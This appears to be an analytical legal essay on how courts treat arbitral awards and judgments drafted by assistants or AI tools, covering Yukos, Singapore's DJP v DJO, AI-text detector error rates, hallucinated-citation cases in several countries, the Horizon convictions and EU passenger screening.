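The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) rejected Russia's complaint about the assistant without giving reasons. Dutch law allows this if a complaint raises no question that matters for the unity or development of the law. Advocate General Vlas (2021) had devoted part of his advisory opinion to the assistant and recommended dismissing the whole appeal. The ruling leaves the Hague court's approach in place, but lawyers should not cite it as the Supreme Court's own view of how much an assistant may write.

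The judges did quash the Hague court's judgments on another point, because it had wrongly refused to consider Russia's claim that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration, and they sent that issue to the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal's Judgement in arbitration case Yukos* (2021) explains that the Hague ruling became final on all the issues where Russia's complaints had failed. Russia lost on fraud too, and OSK's *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal, ending more than a decade of Dutch litigation with the awards intact.

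### The South African test

A South African case about a domestic arbitration shows what can happen when the arbitrator explains himself. In 1999 Peter Reynolds, an attorney with about forty years' experience, arbitrated a dispute over the sale of a pharmaceutical benefits business. The parties had agreed that he could have an assistant, and they later agreed to pay the assistant 300 rand an hour, but they had not agreed on what the assistant would do. After the award, the sellers read the fee schedules and argued that the assistant, Dario Milo, had written the judgment. They said they had expected him to do secretarial work and research.

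In *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal held that an arbitrator may use an assistant but may not let the assistant take over the decision. The question in each case is "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". The court advised parties to agree in advance on exactly what the assistant may do. Without such an agreement, it said, the assistant should avoid tasks that might encroach on the arbitrator's normal functions.

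Reynolds passed this test because of his affidavit. He said he had discussed the merits with Milo throughout and told him the result he intended before Milo wrote a rough draft. He disagreed with parts of the draft and spent 15 hours considering it, rewriting it and discussing it with Milo. His fee schedule described some of this work as proof-reading. The sellers offered no facts to contradict him, and the judges saw no reason to doubt him.

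The South African test addresses the right question, but the evidence came mostly from Reynolds, whose conduct was in dispute. The fee schedules confirmed that he had spent time on the draft but could not show what he was thinking. In the lower court, someone suggested hearing oral evidence, which would have let the sellers' lawyers question him, but nobody pursued the suggestion.

The judges also found that Reynolds had wrongly written in the award that neither side relied on a particular condition for payment. The sellers' written argument did raise it, and their lawyer had read that argument out to Reynolds. Whoever wrote the passage may have overlooked the argument. The judges treated the error as an honest mistake in a difficult case and considered it separately from Milo's role. In Singapore, mistakes in an award were part of the evidence of how the arbitrators had prepared it.

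### The copied award in DJP v. DJO

DJO (the courts have hidden the parties' names) manages a network of freight railways in India. Three companies building part of it claimed extra payment after India raised the minimum wage in 2017. Three retired Indian judges heard the case in an arbitration seated in Singapore and ruled for the companies on almost every issue in November 2023.

The presiding arbitrator had also chaired two other arbitrations against DJO about the same wage increase, and both had ended in awards against DJO a few months earlier. His two colleagues in the Singapore case had not sat on either tribunal. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *DJP and others v DJO* (2025), at least 212 of the new award's 451 paragraphs (47%) came from the two earlier awards.

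The contracts and arguments were similar but not identical, and the copied text did not always fit:

- The award quoted a price-adjustment formula from one of the other contracts.
- It referred to calculations by DJO that DJO had not submitted in this arbitration.
- It applied Indian arbitration law to interest and costs instead of Singapore law.
- It did not mention DJO's new argument that the companies had failed to keep the records the contract required.
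- It cited about 60 authorities that neither side had raised.

A judge of the Singapore International Commercial Court set the award aside for breach of natural justice, the rules that a decision-maker must be unbiased and hear both sides. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision in April 2025. It held that a fair-minded observer would reasonably suspect that the tribunal had approached the case with a closed mind, because it had started from the earlier decisions. The award also drew on material from outside the case that the parties had no chance to address. Only the tribunal's president had access to that material, so the three arbitrators were not on an equal footing.

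The companies argued that the president had merely taken a "short cut" to express what the tribunal had already decided, and that none of the mistakes affected the result. The judges answered that DJO was complaining about the whole process, and that the mistakes were evidence of what had gone wrong. They therefore refused to excuse the mistakes one by one or to uphold the parts of the award that had no mistakes.

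Rajah & Tann Asia, whose Singapore firm acted for the companies, says this is apparently the first decision of its kind in the Commonwealth. The decision does not forbid all copying. The judges said that an arbitrator who copies undisputed facts may do nothing wrong, and one who copies a textbook without attribution may be unprofessional without being unfair. An arbitrator may also decide two related disputes the same way. In an earlier Singapore case, the court upheld an award by an arbitrator who did so, because the parties had been able to comment on his first award and he had explained how the two cases differed.

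### Why copied text proved more than writing style

The Singapore case did not need a linguist, because DJO had been a party to all three arbitrations and could compare the awards itself. The companies did not dispute how much had been copied. DJO was partly lucky to discover the copying, since awards are normally confidential, which the judges noted makes copying much harder to detect. If a different railway operator had lost the first two cases, DJO would probably never have known that half of its award came from them.

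The president in the Singapore case also copied the wrong material, since the paragraphs were about other contracts. Valasek, by contrast, had worked on the Yukos file, so even a chapter he wrote alone would have dealt with the evidence and arguments in that case.

The mistakes in the Singapore award mattered most because they suggested that nobody had checked the text, whereas the linguists in the Yukos case could only say who had written that award. An arbitrator comparing the draft with the file should notice a wrong formula, a wrong statute and calculations that nobody had submitted. The judges did not know what had passed between the three arbitrators, but they remarked that if the president's colleagues had been unaware of the copying, it was hard to see how they could have read the draft diligently and missed some of the errors.

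The courts also applied different tests. In The Hague, Russia had to prove that the arbitrators had delegated part of their decision. DJO only had to show what a reasonable observer would suspect, which a court can often judge from the award itself. The Singapore judges said they were not accusing the tribunal of bad faith. A Dutch court might have wanted more evidence from DJO, and a Singapore court would not necessarily have annulled the Yukos awards, since a busy assistant is weaker grounds for suspicion than a wrong formula.

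### From assistants to software

Mondaq takes the rulings on tribunal secretaries as a guide to AI, and notes that courts in France, Germany, England, Switzerland and Belgium have likewise dismissed complaints about secretaries. On this view, an arbitrator may use a program to help with an award but not let it decide. Milo, the assistant in the South African case and now a partner in a law firm, agrees. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) says there can be little doubt that a court would set aside an award if the arbitrator had effectively delegated the decision to an AI tool.

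The principle also applies to software, because it concerns what the arbitrator did, regardless of who helped. But the courts that accepted drafts by assistants made factual assumptions that fit software less well.

One assumption is that the assistant knew what the arbitrators thought. Milo attended the hearings and had heard Reynolds's views before he began to write. A program has only the information someone gives it. If an arbitrator uploads the file and types "write the section on damages", the draft cannot reflect her view, because she has not expressed one. A court should therefore be slower to presume that a program's draft carried out the arbitrator's instructions, and should ask what those instructions were.

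The Hague court's requirement that arbitrators check an assistant's text also takes more work to meet when a program wrote the text. A human assistant who is unsure about a precedent can say so and is unlikely to invent one, but a language model's text may sound equally confident about real and invented cases. A quick read that is adequate for a trusted colleague's draft may therefore be inadequate for a program's.

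Another difference is that parties often do not know that an arbitrator uses AI, whereas the parties in South Africa had agreed to an assistant and Russia at least knew that Valasek existed. Parties can consent to AI, and Milo cites the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, introduced in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes without witnesses. The program summarises the submissions, the parties check the summaries, and a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises the program's draft award. A party that accepted this procedure could hardly complain later that a machine wrote the first draft, but it could still complain if the human had not reviewed it.

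The available evidence also changes when a program replaces the assistant. The challenges in The Hague and South Africa began with an assistant's bill for 2,625 hours, and there is no such bill for a program's work. The arbitrator's own time sheet may become more informative, since a charge of six hours for a 300-page award would need explaining. Comparing writing styles becomes less reliable, because a language model given an arbitrator's earlier awards can imitate their style. But software can keep logs of instructions and drafts, while conversations between an arbitrator and an assistant leave no such record.

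The Singapore ruling is the easiest to apply to software, because DJO did not have to prove who or what had assembled the text. Suppose an arbitrator asks a program to draft an award modeled on her last three. The program could easily reproduce the wrong formula and the wrong statute, and the losing party could make DJO's argument without mentioning AI. The judges also warned against copying one side's submissions, which may suggest that the arbitrator adopted that side's position without thinking. An award that a program drafted from the claimant's closing brief would raise the same suspicion.

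Unlike Russia and the South African sellers, the state in the mining case has a witness from inside the tribunal who says that nobody checked the damages section. The arbitrators could reply with affidavits like Reynolds's, and whoever heard the challenge would have to decide whom to believe.

### What an AI-text detector could add

A party without such a witness may run the award through an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable. Others are trained on large collections of human and machine writing. In LaPaglia's case, a clerk asked a chatbot for its opinion, which is not the same as using a detector.

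Suppose that programs write 10% of awards, and that a detector flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the awards that humans wrote. Of 1,000 awards, 100 are machine-written and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 human awards. So 90 of the 135 flagged awards are machine-written:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 67%

A third of the flagged awards were therefore written by the arbitrators themselves, even though the detector correctly identifies 95% of human texts. That share depends strongly on the false-alarm rate and on how common machine-written awards are, which nobody knows.

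| Share of awards written by a program | Chance that a flagged award is machine-written, 5% false alarms | The same, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 30% | 89% | 97% |

A 67% chance is more than the balance of probabilities requires, so a court that accepted these figures could in theory find on the detector's result alone that a program wrote the award, but it should be reluctant to do so. The 10% is a guess, and the losing party chooses which detector results to show the court. If it tries five independent detectors, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that at least one flags a human-written award is about 23%. A court should at least ask how many detectors the party used and what each one found.

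Real error rates can be much worse than those in the example. OpenAI reported that the detector it released in January 2023 caught 26% of the machine-written texts in its test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. At those rates, if 10% of awards were machine-written, only 24% of flagged awards would be machine-written. OpenAI withdrew the detector six months later because of its low accuracy. Newer detectors probably do much better on long, unedited texts.

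But awards are hard to test. They contain standard phrases, quotations from contracts and long procedural histories, which are predictable whoever writes them. Many arbitrators write in a second language, and some use a program only to correct their grammar. A typical award might combine an arbitrator's reasoning, a secretary's summary of the facts and a machine translation of the witness statements, so a single score for the whole document would mean little. Before relying on a detector, a court would need to know its error rates on awards of known authorship, including awards that a program drafted and a person then edited.

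### Certain authorship, unknown supervision

Even a perfect detector would not answer the main question, which is whether the arbitrator checked the draft against the evidence or signed it unread, because the draft would get the same score in either case.

In the detector example, suppose also that half of the arbitrators who let a program write their awards supervise it properly, and that the detector flags both groups equally often. A flagged award then has only a 33% probability of being both machine-written and unsupervised, which falls short of the balance of probabilities. Careful arbitrators may edit the draft so much that the detector misses it, which would raise the figure somewhat, but a court could not reliably tell by how much.

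Human authorship doesn't prove supervision either. The paragraphs copied in the Singapore case came from awards that no one has suggested were written by AI, so even a perfect AI-text detector would not have flagged them.

A losing party with limited money should therefore probably compare the award with the file before paying for a detector or a linguist. It should look for clauses from another contract, evidence that nobody submitted, and arguments that the tribunal attributes to the wrong side or leaves out. A careful reader can miss one such mistake, as Reynolds may have, but several obvious ones are hard to explain if anyone read the draft properly. This search works only if the draft contains mistakes.

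## National judgments reopened or left standing after a judge's suspected use of AI

Readers have also found obvious mistakes in national court judgments that judges are suspected of having written with AI. These cases show how judges treat one another's decisions after such a discovery, a problem no international court seems to have faced yet. They could also influence international law directly. Under Article 38 of its Statute, the ICJ applies general principles of law that nations recognise, and lawyers find these principles largely by comparing national systems. A few rulings from a few countries do not amount to a principle, but a state that objected to the use of software in a decision would cite them.

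### FJL v. TGO

In November 2025 a divorced father in Johannesburg asked the High Court to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge (a lawyer serving temporarily as a judge) refused and ordered him to keep them enrolled and pay the fees. The father applied for leave to appeal, which normally suspends an order. In March 2026 the acting judge refused the application and lifted the suspension so that the children could stay at the school while their father petitioned a higher court.

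The father brought an urgent appeal against the lifting of the suspension. Shortly before three judges heard it, his lawyers sent them a list of errors in the March judgment. According to the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), the mother's lawyers accepted the list, and a senior law librarian had confirmed it. The parties counted 11 discrepancies, although the table in the judgment has 12 rows. Most involved real cases given the wrong reference or quotations from other cases. The acting judge had also cited a case that does not exist, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs, and had wrongly recorded that the mother's junior lawyer supplied some of the references.

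All three judges dismissed the appeal on 31 July 2026. Two thought the order was correct and saw no need to discuss AI. The father's lawyers had conceded that the errors did not make the judgment void.

Judge Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She considered AI the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because he had not had a chance to respond. If she had been able to conclude that a machine had really made the decision, she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court. Instead, she decided the question again with real authorities, as the father's lawyers had asked. The father lost again, mainly because he had created the crisis by stopping the fees.

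Opperman also said she would send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, so that it could investigate the acting judge. The other two judges did not join the referral. Opperman chose the Council over the body that disciplines judges because the Council's power over him continues after his temporary appointment ends.

Milo calls her judgment the common law world's leading discussion of the risk that judges delegate decisions to AI. But it is one judge's opinion on a question her two colleagues declined to consider. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* adds that the right she describes may be almost impossible to enforce. Even with a list of undisputed errors, she could conclude only that AI use was a plausible explanation, and South African law gives the parties no access to a judge's drafts.

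Three judges did reconsider the father's case under genuine law, so it mattered less who or what had written the March judgment. If a state found the same errors in an ICSID award, an annulment committee could not reconsider the state's case in this way.

### Zero tolerance in India

Opperman quoted a much stricter decision that the Supreme Court of India had given four weeks earlier, *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). An insolvency tribunal in Mumbai had relied on six precedents when it allowed a bank to start insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another company's loans. The Supreme Court recorded that three of the precedents do not exist. The other three are real but do not contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted, and it cited one of them under the wrong name. The bank stated on affidavit that its lawyers had not supplied the cases.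 An appeal tribunal had repeated the whole list and upheld the decision without noticing the errors.

The Supreme Court set both decisions aside without considering whether the company owed the money. It said that a decision based on invented precedents "is no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the precedents affected the outcome, and that even an iota of such material is enough to invalidate a decision.

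This rule drops the materiality requirement, which the judge in the Quebec case kept. It is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their citations. However, the burden falls on the parties. The bank had done nothing wrong, as far as the judgment shows, and had to argue its application again almost two years after winning it. The Supreme Court tried to limit the harm by asking the tribunal to decide within two weeks if possible.

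If such a decision is "no decision", a losing party might try to challenge it ten years later. The judges did not address this, but they said that someone has to set the decision aside, which suggests that it remains in effect until a court does so.

### The chatbot's phrase in Esquel

In June 2025 Judge Carlos Richeri of Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced Raúl Payalef to two and a half years in prison. La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) reports that the ruling still contained a phrase beginning "Here is point IV reedited". This was presumably the opening line of a chatbot's answer.

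Payalef's lawyers appealed against the conviction and the sentence. According to the appeal chamber's decision, *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, they argued, among other things, that nothing justified a sentence above the minimum and that the judge had misunderstood an earlier conviction. The chamber did not rule on any of these arguments. On 15 October 2025 (CIJur, *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, 2025), it annulled the conviction on its own initiative because of the phrase and ordered a new trial.

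The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) already allowed judges to use generative AI if they removed personal data, kept effective control and critically reviewed the result. The chamber did not treat the phrase as an automatic breach of these rules, but concluded from the whole case that Richeri had departed from them in important respects. Even if his judgment appeared reasoned, nobody could verify how the reasoning had come about.

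The prosecutors appealed, and in March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, it held that a court may annul a judgment only for substantial harm to a constitutional guarantee or concrete prejudice to a party. An appeal court reviews the reasons a judge gives, and the judge does not have to account for the materials he used in his deliberations, which are secret. The court confirmed that judges must follow the AI rules, which it had adopted less than a year earlier, but it did not confirm that a breach is a ground for annulment.

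They sent the case to a new panel, which must decide the appeal Payalef's lawyers originally brought. His conviction therefore stands for now, but he could still win on ordinary grounds.

The highest court also said that human control must be real and critical and must come before the ruling, but under its approach a party can hardly ever test whether it was. A judge who pasted in thirty pages without reading them would be safe as long as the pages made sense. The leftover phrase is decent evidence that Richeri did not carefully read point IV before signing, much like the wrong formula in the Singapore award. It does not show that the program decided anything, since "reedited" suggests that it was revising an existing text, which may have been Richeri's own.

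The court's restraint is easier to defend because an appeal was pending, so other judges could still examine the evidence and the sentence. Applying the same reasoning at the ICJ would be much harsher, because its judgments cannot be appealed.

### ChatGPT after the decision in Colombia

A Colombian judge disclosed that he had used ChatGPT, and his ruling was left standing. The mother of an autistic boy had asked a court to order his health insurer to waive its fees and pay for his transport to therapy. A municipal judge ruled for her in December 2022. The circuit judge who upheld that decision the next month put questions to ChatGPT 3.5 and copied its answers into his judgment.

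Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional de Colombia, 2024) and concluded that the judge, not an AI, had decided it. His judgment stated his conclusion, identified the constitutional rules and a precedent with the same facts, and applied them to the boy before it introduced the questions to ChatGPT. The Court therefore found no breach of due process, though it criticised the judge for not fully meeting the standards of transparency and responsibility. He did protect the boy's privacy by not entering the boy's details into ChatGPT.

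The order of the steps in a judgment is weak evidence of the order in which the judge took them. The Colombian judge could have consulted ChatGPT before writing his own reasons. The arbitrator in Quebec also said that he had reasoned first and used the program later, and the court annulled his award. The Colombian judge is easier to believe because he disclosed his use of ChatGPT without being asked and the municipal judge had already reached the same result.

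The Constitutional Court also had little reason to annul a ruling in the boy's favour. Instead, it extended the ruling by ordering the insurer to pay for transport to all his treatment, not just therapy. It gave the council that administers the judiciary four months to publish guidance on generative AI.

El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that defence lawyers in a Colombian criminal case found a draft conviction in the digital court file before closing arguments. The draft assessed the evidence, imposed 18 years in prison and showed signs of AI use. The Supreme Court overruled a court in Cali and protected the defendant's right to an impartial trial. The draft's timing suggested that someone had decided the outcome before hearing the defence, which would have been just as damaging if a person had written every word.

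### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

Two American federal judges corrected their own decisions without waiting for an appeal court. On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against CorMedix, a drug company. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers wrote to him. According to Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, they complained that the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, quoted passages that do not appear in the cited decisions and misstated the outcomes of some cases.

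Neals withdrew the opinion, and in a corrected one in late August he again refused to dismiss the lawsuit (Law360, *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*, 2025). He later explained in a letter to the courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against his chambers' policy. He wrote that the quick withdrawal had avoided any irreparable harm, but one of the lawyers said the opinion had already been cited as precedent in other cases (The Washington Times, 2025).

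On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order misquoted the law and named people who were not parties to the case. He replaced the order, and the original disappeared from the public docket, according to News From The States. That made it harder for outsiders to see what had gone wrong, and Grassley asked both judges to restore their original orders to the record.

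In October both judges admitted that their staff had used generative AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Wingate now requires a second person to review every draft, and his staff must attach a printed copy of every case cited. Neals has banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions. The courts had already issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, after both faulty orders. The guidance warns against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users verify all AI output (Administrative Office of the United States Courts, 2025).

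The judges could act quickly because neither order was final. An American federal judge can generally revise an interim order any time before final judgment. After that, a party has to apply under Rule 60 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, normally within a year if it relies on a mistake or new evidence. The judge who signed an order is well placed to correct it because he can do so without deciding who wrote it. An arbitrator who found the same errors the day after issuing an award would usually be functus officio and unable to replace it.

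### Why some decisions survived

| Case | Did the judge disclose the tool? | Did the result have support without it? | Stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FJL v. TGO* | No, and its use is unproven | Yes, the appeal judges applied the law again | Urgent appeal | Upheld |
| *Singh*, India | No, and its use is inferred | The Supreme Court did not consider this | Second appeal | Set aside |
| Esquel | No | Not yet decided | First appeal | Annulled, then annulment reversed |
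| T-323 | Yes, in the judgment | Yes | Constitutional review | Upheld and extended |
| CorMedix | Only after the withdrawal | Yes, the judge reached the same result again | Before trial | Withdrawn and reissued |
| Mississippi | Only after the withdrawal | The judge issued a corrected order | Before trial | Withdrawn and replaced |

Whether the reviewing judges could reach the same result themselves explains more of these outcomes than any other factor. In Johannesburg and Colombia they could, so they had no need to annul the judgments. India's Supreme Court is the exception because it considered the result irrelevant.

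Disclosure helped the Colombian judge but was not essential, since Richeri disclosed nothing and his ruling also survived. Giammalva Bonfigli's *Copiar y pegar* compares the Esquel annulment with T-323 and notes that both courts relied on the principle of the natural judge, the right to be tried by the judge whom the law designates. They still reached opposite results. The principle forbids a machine from taking the judge's place, but the courts had to decide whether that had happened.

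The seriousness of a case explains little about how courts respond. The harshest rule comes from a dispute over a loan guarantee, while Payalef's conviction still stands even though prison was at stake. The harm that reopening would cause seems to matter more. The South African judges did not want to take two children out of their school mid-year, and an annulment in Colombia might have delayed a disabled boy's treatment.

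All these courts acted while the law still provided an ordinary way to correct the decision, and none had to reopen a judgment years after the last deadline.

### The Horizon convictions

The British Parliament reopened hundreds of old criminal convictions at once because of faulty software, though that software supplied evidence and did not advise any court. In 1999, the state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them itself. More than 900 people were convicted in cases involving Horizon, many after pleading guilty.

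Judges and juries decided these cases themselves, and defendants could in theory dispute the computer's figures. In practice this was very difficult, because the Post Office did not disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems, and English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise.

In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal then quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it because Horizon's data had been essential to those prosecutions and there was no independent evidence of a loss. It upheld the other three convictions, which did not meet this test.

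By January 2024, about three years after the first successful appeals, courts had overturned fewer than 100 convictions. At that pace, overturning the rest would have taken roughly another 25 years. Many subpostmasters had not appealed, often because they no longer trusted the courts, and some had died. In many old cases the records were gone, so Horizon's part was hard to show. A television drama about the scandal had just made the delay a national issue, and ministers announced a law within days.

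The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 took effect in May and covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It quashed every conviction that met its conditions. The offence had to be of a certain type, such as theft or false accounting, and allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018. The defendant had to have worked in a post office that was using Horizon. Defendants did not have to apply or prove that Horizon had been wrong in their own cases. Scotland passed a similar law the same year.

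Critics objected that deciding who is guilty is the courts' job. A parliament that can cancel plainly unjust convictions can also cancel convictions that embarrass the government. Ministers replied that the scandal was exceptional and that the Act should not become a precedent, but a later government can still treat it as one.

The Act also cleared people without examining their cases, and ministers accepted that some of them were probably guilty. In response, they required claimants to sign a statement that they had not committed the offence before receiving compensation. Anyone who signed falsely risked prosecution for fraud. This protected public money, but guilty people's convictions remained quashed.

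Out of respect for the judges, Parliament excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld. So a subpostmaster who had never appealed was cleared automatically, while one who had appealed and lost remained convicted.

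## Passenger screening and travel authorisation in the European Union

The subpostmasters needed an Act of Parliament because courts had trusted a computer's figures and could not undo hundreds of convictions quickly. EU law on screening air passengers, by contrast, is written on the assumption that the software will often be wrong. A person has to check each result before the authorities act on it, and a court can examine it afterwards. National officials make these decisions under EU law. Although the decisions are not judgments or awards, they show what human review can look like when the law provides for it in advance.

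### How a passenger becomes a match

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR). According to a 2022 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, these records contain names, travel dates, itinerary, contact and payment details, baggage information and general remarks. The court noted that, taken together, these details can reveal who travels with whom, how much money a passenger has, and even their diet or state of health.

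The PNR Directive of 2016 requires airlines to send passenger name records for flights into and out of the EU to a passenger information unit, an office that each member state sets up to fight terrorism and serious crime. The unit's software assesses every passenger before arrival or departure, whether or not they are suspected of anything. It compares each record with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and can also test it against pre-determined criteria, which describe travel patterns that the unit associates with a crime. A criterion might pick out people who paid cash two days before a long flight, have no baggage and are using a route popular with drug couriers.

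A database match often flags the wrong person, because many people share a name and a reservation may not include a date of birth. Screening criteria can flag an innocent passenger even when every fact in the record is correct, such as a man who books late, pays cash and carries little luggage because he is flying to his father's funeral.

European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* lists the articles under which staff must review each match individually and by non-automated means. The directive also forbids authorities from basing a decision that seriously affects a passenger solely on the automated result.

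### Ligue des droits humains

In July 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law that implements the directive. Belgian law allows an association to do this without an affected passenger, as *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains. The Constitutional Court sent ten questions to the Court of Justice.

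The Court of Justice of the European Union answered them in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) in June 2022. It upheld the directive but read it narrowly. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), states that the powers must be limited to what is strictly necessary. For example, a member state may extend the system to flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

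The judges also ruled that a unit may compare records only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have issued an alert about, according to the copy of the press release published by IEU Monitoring. The unit may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment, the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review.

One reason is the word "pre-determined", since a criterion is not determined in advance if the program can rewrite it. The other reason matters more for closed decisions. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reports that the judges feared AI could be so opaque that nobody could tell why a program had flagged a passenger. The passenger would then lose her right to an effective remedy in court, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. So before the authority starts using a tool, it has to ask whether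 a court could later examine the tool's results. An ICJ judge, by contrast, can use any program he likes, and the losing state has to look for a remedy afterwards.

The judges' ban on models that change their own criteria may not cover a model that engineers train once and then freeze. Their reasoning still applies to such a model, because a passenger would find it just as hard to learn why it had picked her out.

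The judgment is also fairly specific about what the human reviewers must do:

- The member state must lay down clear and precise rules for the review.
- The unit must give its staff objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminated.
- The unit must keep records of the review, so that it and outside supervisors can check whether the processing was lawful.
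- If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's result.

Verfassungsblog (2023) adds that the rules are meant to make practice uniform across the member states. They also require a passenger information unit to be able to produce its records, which fills a gap in the Hague court's ruling on the Yukos awards. That ruling let the tribunal withhold any description of its assistant's work.

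A passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court, although the unit does not have to show her the criteria before she sues. If she sues, the court must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs applied them. She may see them too, unless that would threaten state security.

A passenger's main difficulty is finding out that the screening produced a match. A customs officer who searches her suitcase may not tell her why he chose it, and if he finds nothing, she will probably go home and forget about it. The right to go to court is therefore most useful to passengers who faced visible consequences, such as an arrest or a missed flight. Some legal scholars think the judges underestimated the risk of discrimination. A criterion that doesn't mention ethnicity can still select mostly people of one origin if it relies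 on certain routes and payment methods.

### Five matches out of six

The judges noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers found at least five out of six matches to be wrong. The European Commission's 2020 review of the directive gives the underlying rates. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of all passengers, and the units passed on 0.11% to the police or other authorities for further examination. Of a million passengers, the software therefore flagged 5,900, and the reviewers passed on 1,100 and discarded 4,800:

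(0.59 − 0.11) / 0.59 ≈ 81%

This is close to the judges' five out of six (83%). It is also a very high override rate, so the reviewers are not approving everything on their screens. The Strasbourg court does not publish an override rate for its single judges.

The judges called the number of false matches "fairly substantial" but did not strike the system down. Verfassungsblog quotes them as holding that the system's suitability essentially depends on whether the later human check works properly. If the reviewers had approved every match, about five times as many passengers would have come under suspicion.

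However, the rate is limited evidence of the quality of the review. Suppose that 4,800 of the 5,900 matches are people who merely share a name with a suspect, and the other 1,100 are hard cases. One reviewer discards the 4,800 by comparing dates of birth and passes on the rest without further study. Another does the same comparison, but studies each hard case for an hour before deciding that it deserves a closer look. Both discard 81% of the matches, but only the second has supervised the software on the hard cases.

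The override rate also depends on how good the software is. If the units obtained every passenger's date of birth, most of the mistaken identities would disappear before review, and the rate might fall to 20% without any reviewer becoming less careful. The 0.11% are people whom a reviewer thought worth examining, not confirmed criminals, and some of them were certainly innocent. A unit could learn more by giving a sample of matches to a second team that does not know the first team's answers, or by adding matches it knows to be false. Researchers have run such experiments on other reviewers.

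### How ETIAS will decide

The EU has designed a similar procedure for a decision that directly affects far more people. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will cover visitors who do not need a visa, such as Canadians, Serbians and Britons. The Belgian Immigration Office states that these visitors will need a valid authorisation to enter and stay in 30 European countries. The authorisation will cost €20 and normally last three years.

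Suppose a 24-year-old waiter from Niš in Serbia applies for travel authorisation. He fills in an online form about his identity, passport, education and occupation, and answers questions about criminal convictions and stays in war zones. The central system compares his answers with EU databases on wanted people, visas and border crossings, with Europol and Interpol data, and with a watchlist of people the authorities link to terrorism or serious crime.

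ETIAS also applies screening rules, which the 2018 regulation describes as an algorithm that enables profiling. Their risk indicators combine characteristics such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, level of education and type of job. The indicators must be based on evidence, such as statistics on visitors who overstayed, and may not rely on sex or age alone. An indicator could still select young men from Niš who work in restaurants, if enough of them had overstayed.

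| Stage | Who acts | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | The central system | No hit: the system grants the authorisation. A hit: the file goes to a person |
| Verification | The ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency | A false hit: the unit removes it. A real or doubtful hit: the file goes to a member state |
| Manual processing | The ETIAS National Unit of the responsible state | The unit assesses the risk, asks for documents if necessary, and grants or refuses |
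| Appeal | The authorities or courts of the state that refused, under its national law | They can overturn the refusal |

The software can therefore approve an application by itself, but a person must make any decision to refuse one. Most applicants will get an answer within minutes and the rest normally within four days, according to TripByTrip's *European Union, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway, Liechtenstein introduce European Travel Information and Authorisation* (2024), which quotes the official website. The decision can take longer if the national unit asks for more information or an interview.

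The verification at Frontex should catch mistaken identities, but it will do little to help the waiter. He really is a 24-year-old waiter from Niš, so his data match the indicator. The national unit has to assess whether he personally is likely to overstay. The regulation forbids that unit to decide automatically on the basis of a risk indicator and requires it to assess every applicant individually.

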